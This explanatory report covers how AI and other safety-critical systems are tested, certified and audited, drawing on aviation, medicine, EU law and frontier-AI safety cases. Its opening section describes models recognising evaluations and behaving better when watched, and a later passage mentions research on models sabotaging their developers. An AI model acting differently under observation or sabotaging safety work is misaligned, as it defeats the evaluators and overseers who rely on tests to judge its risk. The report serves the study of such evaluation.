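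A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This does little harm to an ability test if the model still tries its best, but it can ruin a test of tendencies because the model may behave better than it otherwise would. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its automated audits. Several generations of models have appeared since, so an assessor should ask for a figure for the model being assessed.

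If a model can recognise tests, the results can greatly understate how often it does something harmful. Suppose it does so in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, a fifth of the rate users will experience.

Evaluators have several ways to reduce the problem of models recognising tests. They build tests from records of real use, which contain clutter and spelling mistakes that invented examples lack. They read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though it may suspect one without writing so. They can also compare how the model behaves when told the situation is real and when told it is a test. Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This requires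 access to the model's internals, which gives outside evaluators a practical reason to insist on the deep access that the EU Code describes.

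## How much testing is enough

Even a well-designed test covers only a small part of the situations a system will meet in use. If the system passes every case, the assessor still has to work out how high its failure rate could be despite that result.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

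(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is very close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no failures, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 cases. For 99% confidence, the formula is p ≈ 4.6/n.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate worse than 1 in 1,000 would get through this many tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on how likely that was before the tests.

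Only relevant cases count toward the size of a test. To show that a sepsis alert misses no more than 1 septic patient in 1,000, a hospital must test it on 3,000 septic patients without a miss. If 5% of admitted patients have sepsis, that takes 60,000 admissions.

A few failures weaken the claim but don't destroy it.

| Failures in 3,000 tests | 95% upper bound | Highest plausible rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
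| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | About 1 in 390 |

When developers fix the fault behind a single failure in 3,000 tests, they should start the count again. The 2,999 passes came from the old version, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. Developers are often tempted to report those passes as a clean record instead.

Good systems can fail this test too. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, while one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly confident of demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs a system about ten times better than that.

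Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the system. In a hospital group with 2,000 septic patients a year, that rate means two missed patients a year. For a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day, it means a million failures a day.

The rule of three also requires independent tests. Ten readings from each of 300 patients make 3,000 records, but if the program gets all of a patient's readings right or all of them wrong, they count as only 300 tests and the bound is 1 in 100. The test inputs must also resemble those in real use, and they don't if the hospital's patients are older than those in the test or if a model detects that it is being tested. The bound doesn't cover attackers, because they choose inputs to cause failures rather than at random. Finally, the tester must catch every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of the harmful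 answers, the true bound is twice as high.

### Why testing cannot reach aviation's targets

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is 10^-9 per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

Two papers published in 1993 used this kind of reasoning to show that testing alone cannot establish such reliability for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

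Engineers hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix but on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even the fastest-improving program would have needed 45,000 years.

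Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress in testing slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that someone with no prior opinion, after seeing a program run for T hours without failing, should put the chance of another t hours without failure at T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An even chance of a billion further hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

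Evidence about how the developers work gives only limited assurance. If all ten products made with a method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 11 in 12, chance of success and a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation than in 1993. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the fixed ceilings, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

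### How aviation makes up the difference

Aircraft makers supplement testing with redundancy, controlled development and service experience. Redundancy works well against hardware failures. If three computers vote and each fails independently in one run in a million, two of them fail together in about three runs in a trillion.

Separate teams writing the same software can make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that never speak to each other will tend to write programs that fail on the same ones. A developer who uses one language model to check another should expect a similar problem, particularly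 if both were trained on much the same text.

Testing can't show whether errors are independent at these levels either. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not include a single joint failure.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, governs how developers build the software. They write requirements, break them into more detailed ones and write code to meet those. An assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that no requirement justifies.

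Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. At design assurance level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

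None of this produces a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini object to requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that can't show it. They add that nobody has properly recorded how well the recommended practices work. Their critics reply that the standard was right not to demand a demonstration that nobody could give. That is a fair defence of the standard, but careful development still isn't evidence of a failure probability of 10^-9.

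Service experience provides far more hours than any laboratory could, but even those may not be enough. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft logs 90 million hours over 30 years without a single such failure, that record supports an upper limit of about one failure per 30 million hours, which is more than thirty times the target rate. Manufacturers therefore like to change proven designs in small steps, so that most of the old record still applies.

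### Neural networks in aircraft

A trained neural network doesn't fit a standard that relies on tracing code to requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explains the difficulties. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, not from written requirements. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercised doesn't help, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

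The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which extends the usual controls to data and training. The developer must show that the data suit the intended conditions, test the model on separate data and quantify how well it will perform on new cases. The developer must also show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude networks at levels A and B, the two strictest, and accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples.

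Most of the European framework is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its third concept paper, which adds systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no person present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

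The FAA works project by project. Where existing rules don't fit, it agrees with the applicant on how to show compliance and records the method in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only level D. Collins supplied the network's design, operating conditions and test results, along with details of the training data. The FAA's approach should produce practical experience sooner than Europe's, but a level D trial provides little evidence about how to approve a network that could cause a crash.

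A joint standard for both sides of the Atlantic is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two industry bodies writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

### Checking every case: ACAS Xu and safety nets

For one aircraft system, engineers can check every input on a list rather than just a sample. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that recommends which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. Even a much reduced version of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

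A network that reproduces the table imperfectly might direct an aircraft to turn towards the one it should avoid. An early response was formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a network has a given property for every input in a range. The Reluplex tool proved ten such properties for early ACAS Xu networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

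A "safety net" is a simpler solution. Engineers run the network on every entry in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks this table of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built such systems for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance tables (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of entries and the corrections covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

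The result agrees with the original table at every point on its grid, which random sampling could not establish. But aircraft also fly between those points, so the system must round each reading to a grid point or use an answer that nobody has checked. An earlier safety net covered continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The full tables can also be up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

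The method works only if someone already has a table of the right answers for every input. Nobody has such a table for septic patients or for conversations with a chatbot. Any mistake in the table will carry over to the new system, because the engineers check only that the system matches the table.

### How medicine sizes its trials

Drug developers don't try to prove that a drug almost never causes harm. They size a phase 3 trial mainly to detect the benefit they expect. For an outcome such as death, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

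n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. The 7.84 comes from the usual choices of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial of a drug expected to cut deaths from 20% to 15% needs about 900 people per group. If the drug is expected to cut them only to 17.5%, the trial needs about 3,800 per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

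The same formula works for tests of AI. In the biology laboratory trial with novices, researchers expected success rates of 19% and 40%. For those rates, the formula gives 70 people in each group, close to the number they recruited.

Trials sized this way can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000 and all 3,000 people in a trial take it. The chance that none of them is harmed is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. If half of them take a placebo instead, the chance of missing the harm rises to 86%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, about 30,000 people would have to take the drug. If the harm is a heart attack, one case would hardly stand out, since some of the 30,000 would have had heart attacks without the drug.

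A drug trial can miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients. If 2 million patients later take the drug, about 200 will suffer that harm. Regulators accept this possibility when the benefit is large enough, and rely on monitoring after approval to find what the trial missed. An AI developer can reasonably do the same with a sepsis alert that saves many more patients than it harms and that hospitals can switch off. The approach is much less suitable where a single failure could be catastrophic, because monitoring would detect it too late.

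### Levy and Perl's certificate

The certification scheme that Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 tries to give AI regulators a number to check. It works as follows:

1. An authority sets the highest tolerable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it.
2. The developer draws a random set of inputs that the system already classifies correctly.
3. A program called RoMA makes many small random changes to each input and records how confident the system is in its most favoured wrong answer.
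4. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to transform them if they don't.
5. From the curve, it calculates the chance that a wrong answer would win.
6. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the authority's limit.

One proposed scheme uses the example of a car's emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. It takes aviation's failure limit of 10^-9 per hour and divides it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. This division is useful because a regulator can see which condition uses up most of the allowance. The example includes no test results from a real car.

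The bell curve lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few samples. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer an average score of 0.20 across 1,000 altered images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and errs if the score passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

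The extra confidence comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. If 1 altered image in 10,000 triggers a completely different response, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The sampled scores could then fit the curve perfectly, and RoMA would estimate a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified. A test for normality can't rule this out, because it checks the curve only where there are samples.

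The margin in the last step causes the opposite problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for almost any average but is very conservative for rare events. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence requires 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, which would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs a second. The zero-failure bound would need only 4.6 billion tests, all without a failure.

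The published checks of RoMA don't reach these levels. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. On text with random typing errors, one estimate was 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy is very good for a robustness score, but the 0.17-percentage-point error is 1.7 million times the braking system's allowance.

In the typing-error tests, the scores also often failed the normality test. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the conditions until the scores pass. This could defeat the purpose of having an authority set the conditions first, because a developer might certify the system only for situations that suit the method. A narrower certificate would be acceptable if the authority approved the change and the developer kept the system out of the excluded situations.

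The random changes represent natural disturbances, such as dirt on a lens. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks. Their certificate would give little assurance against an attack, because an attacker will search for an alteration that fools the system even if only one in a billion does.

An authority could still set a maximum failure rate of, say, 1 in 1,000, specify the conditions and require 3,000 tests on fresh cases without a failure. Such a rule wouldn't need the bell curve or Hoeffding's inequality, and another laboratory could repeat the test.

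### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one good answer proves little. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without using tricks to get round their safeguards. For each request, they took each model's most likely answer, then drew 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer for four of the models.

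| Model | Most likely answer | 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would look unsafe for that reason alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge made this mistake less often, at least on that model's answers.

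Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sampled from that version and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 5 chance in the unsafe version and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original. Out of 500 samples, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model.

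This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the risk of another.

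*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the variety of requests a model receives. The researchers measured the chance that each test request would produce a given harmful output, then looked at how the highest chances grew as they added requests. They could calculate even tiny chances without waiting for the output to appear, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests, using a scale on which the growth is roughly linear, and extended it to estimate the highest chances among a larger number of requests.

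Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^-8 chance of producing the output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has halved, so the method would forecast 10^-2 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests would probably not see the output, but could expect some user to get it fairly easily.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings in which they forecast the riskiest request, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

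These forecasts can show a developer that a clean test is misleading, but they are too rough to certify a precise failure rate. The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular chatbot may face a millionfold increase. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers would not adapt. An assessor can partly check these assumptions by forecasting from one month of a limited trial and comparing the result with the next month's requests. If the forecast is already wrong by a factor of 100, the assessor has little reason to trust it for a full release.

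## Writing the safety case and having it checked

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains a main claim, supporting claims, the evidence for each and any remaining doubts. The argument is needed because test results, such as a refusal rate or a forecast of rare failures, don't by themselves settle whether the system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and health services have since taken it up.

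### A worked example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model can't give serious help with a cyberattack. The argument starts with the easiest ways the model could do harm, because a model that can't do harm in those ways is unlikely to do it in harder ones. Each of these scenarios names an attacker, a method and a target. For example, an amateur might use the model to find and exploit flaws in a hospital's systems as skilfully as a trainee security worker could. The developer then picks tasks that resemble the scenario and compares the model's results with people's.

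The invented case below is about a small model that a company wants to sell for customer service. With its safeguards off, the model solved 3 of 60 hacking tasks, while trainees solved 24.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim: selling access to the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack | Claims 1 to 5 | The company may later publish the weights |
| 1. The easiest harmful scenario is an amateur attacking with a trainee's skill | Records of past attacks, and outside experts | The list may omit a scenario |
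| 2. The 60 tasks stand in for a real attack | Trainees who did well on them also did well in realistic exercises | Real attacks link many steps |
| 3. The model does much worse than trainees | 3 tasks solved, against 24 | The testers may not have brought out its full ability |
| 4. An amateur using the model also does worse than trainees | A trial of amateurs with and without it | Few people took part |
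| 5. The company would notice and contain a new kind of attack | A monitoring plan, and a promise to revise the case | Some victims would be hurt first |

Claim 5 is more modest than the equivalent claim in the template, that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Goemans and colleagues support the template's claim with plans to monitor for and respond to such attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the template goes straight from the claim to the evidence, with no argument connecting them. They are right, because monitoring can reveal a new kind of attack only after it has begun.

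This is an inability argument. A developer whose model has the dangerous ability cannot use it, but can argue that its safeguards would stop the model causing harm (a control argument) or that the model would reliably behave well even without them (a trustworthiness argument). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and have to abandon them as models crossed dangerous thresholds. The most capable models have now crossed such thresholds in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's test network in all 12 runs, after which no one could make an inability argument for it.

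### What a reviewer should attack first

A developer usually defends its test scores well, so a reviewer should start with the steps between claims. In the example, claim 2 replaces a question about hospitals with a question about 60 tasks. If the tasks are a poor substitute, the reviewer may learn very little from even an accurate score. The reviewer should check the list of scenarios next, since nobody tested for anything missing from it. Before running the tests, the company should have chosen the score that would stop the release, as with any risk criterion.

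*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests ranking doubts by how much they would weaken the case, how likely they are to be right and how much work they would take to settle. A reviewer with one week might therefore give the model better tools and rerun ten tasks, which takes two days and could overturn claim 3. Recruiting more amateurs for the trial would take months.

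Small doubts about individual claims add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five supporting claims and the case needs all of them, the chance that the whole case holds is 0.95^5, or about 77%, assuming the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a cyber safety case and found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each part. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about future attacks. Separate lines of argument help. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But much of that gain disappears if both depend on the same 60 tasks.

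They also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate some of these probabilities, so that another reviewer could reproduce the estimates more easily. However, similar models can all make the same mistake.

Confidence in a safety case is separate from the strength of its main claim. A developer can more easily support "no more than a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage" than "no cyber risk". A reviewer who reads that a company is "95% confident" should check which kind of claim the figure refers to.

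Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers write safety cases for frontier models at the end of development. In aviation, test flights only add to the evidence from the rest of development, but in many AI safety cases the only evidence is that the tests found nothing wrong. A case written that late can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. A reviewer can check for this by asking for earlier drafts. If the first draft is dated after the final tests, the case probably didn't influence the design.

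Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related criticism that safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bad reasoning is a real danger when a company asks its staff to defend a conclusion that managers want. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws, which seems the best remedy.

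### What developers have published

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies. The best-known published examples are narrower reports on a single model or danger. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, on their own initiative, sabotage the company's work or safety measures, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the methods and evidence. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the arguments. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

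Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, outside reviewers criticised drafts of its risk assessment, particularly its tests of whether further training could make the models more dangerous. METR's analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew partly on private statements from OpenAI about the abilities it expected in future models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first real audits of a frontier developer, and points out that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. An auditor can do very little with a claim like "we have strong protections" and needs one that can be tested, such as "our filter blocks 99% of these 2,000 requests".

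### Four kinds of checker

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Can it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | The company | The company | Potentially everything | Only if managers agree |
| Paid outside auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | What the contract allows | Not unless a law or contract says so |
| Notified body, a private body authorised by an EU state | The company, from those authorised | The company | Documents and data, and sometimes the model | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
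| Government reviewers | The government | Mostly taxpayers | What a law or agreement allows | Only if a law gives them the power |

Self-assessment has one advantage, which is that nobody knows a system as well as the people who built it. But they may also share the assumptions that caused a fault. An outside auditor brings a fresh view but has a reason to please the client. Companies can also withhold bad results, as some employers did under New York City's hiring law. A notified body has real power, but it too competes for clients, so the authorities that supervise it matter a great deal.

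### Which high-risk systems need an outside body

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Most of the listed uses need no outside body.

| High-risk system | Example | Who checks it before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed use other than biometrics | A program that ranks CVs or marks exams | The provider |
| Biometrics, with official standards applied in full | A lawful emotion-recognition program | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
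| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | The same program | A notified body |
| Regulated product that already needs an outside check | A sepsis alert or chest X-ray tool | The body that checks the product under its own law |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check, a public supervisory authority does it instead of a notified body.

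A provider that checks its own system must confirm that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documents show compliance with each requirement, and that its development and monitoring match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. When a notified body does the check, it examines the quality management system and the technical documents. It can also access the training and test data, demand more tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product.

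The division is based more on existing arrangements, such as the notified bodies that already checked medical devices, than on the level of danger. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published references to them in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets them is presumed to meet the parts of the Act they cover. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing the AI standards, missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, when the two bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

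Until there is a harmonised standard or a substitute from the Commission, a biometrics provider has to use a notified body. The supplier of a CV-screening program can still check its own work, but it has to decide for itself what the Act's general wording requires. Some suppliers offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as proof of compliance. The certificate can show that a supplier is well organised, but it doesn't give the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

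### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a dangerous fault can get through one of the strictest checking systems in the world. Boeing fitted larger engines to a 1960s airliner design and mounted them further forward, which meant the nose tended to rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

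The original version of MCAS acted only at high speed, when the aircraft had both a high nose angle and a high g-force, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS now depended on only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If pilots countered MCAS with the trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

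Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The US House transport committee's final report, in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The FAA bans designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so an accurate rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

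Under American law, the FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees, and they approved much of the MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Different FAA teams had received fragments of the information. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA staff who decided on pilot training, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS.

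Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX. When U.S. flights resumed in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once each time the angle rose too high, and could no longer overpower the pilots.

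The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers and to assign its own safety advisers to them. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approval of critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Managers who interfere with the FAA's delegates face civil penalties.

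For AI too, the hazard rating determines how closely a hazard is examined. If a developer wrongly rates a hazard as minor and a reviewer accepts the rating, both may check the system carefully but in the wrong places. A reviewer should therefore rate the worst hazards before reading the developer's ratings. The safety case should also be reopened if the system becomes able to do more late in development. For example, if a developer lets a chatbot send payments starting a month before launch, an assessment made when it could only answer questions is out of date.

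The technical remedy transfers much less well to AI. Aviation already had a rule that would have caught the fault, and the aircraft already had a second sensor, but a language model's bad judgement doesn't come from one part that engineers can duplicate. The case also doesn't show that regulators should stop relying on company staff altogether. Congress kept delegation but put the delegates under closer public control, and AI regulators have even less expertise of their own than the FAA.

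### Levels of assurance for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify frontier developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead, because the company may run a riskier version internally or change a filter the week after the audit. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe product, such as when a company gives a safe chatbot control of a payment system. Even if the public service is secure, thieves may be able to copy the model from a badly protected research server.

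The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and differences between documents and practice |
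| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also some model internals, logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any concern | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

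The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. The cost estimates are loose, but errors in them are unlikely to matter much to these companies. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue.

An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. A similar review of the 737 MAX might have accepted Boeing's documents and missed the stronger version of MCAS. AAL-2 auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and compare its records with what staff tell them, so they should catch carelessness, but they still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. If a company advertises an "independent audit" without giving the level, readers can't tell how much the auditors checked for themselves.

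Qualified people are probably scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. California's frontier AI law depends on government bodies being able to verify what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), argues that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

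### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the government now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

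- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The arrangement is sensible, particularly because the auditors report to the board committee as well as to the managers they check. But the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

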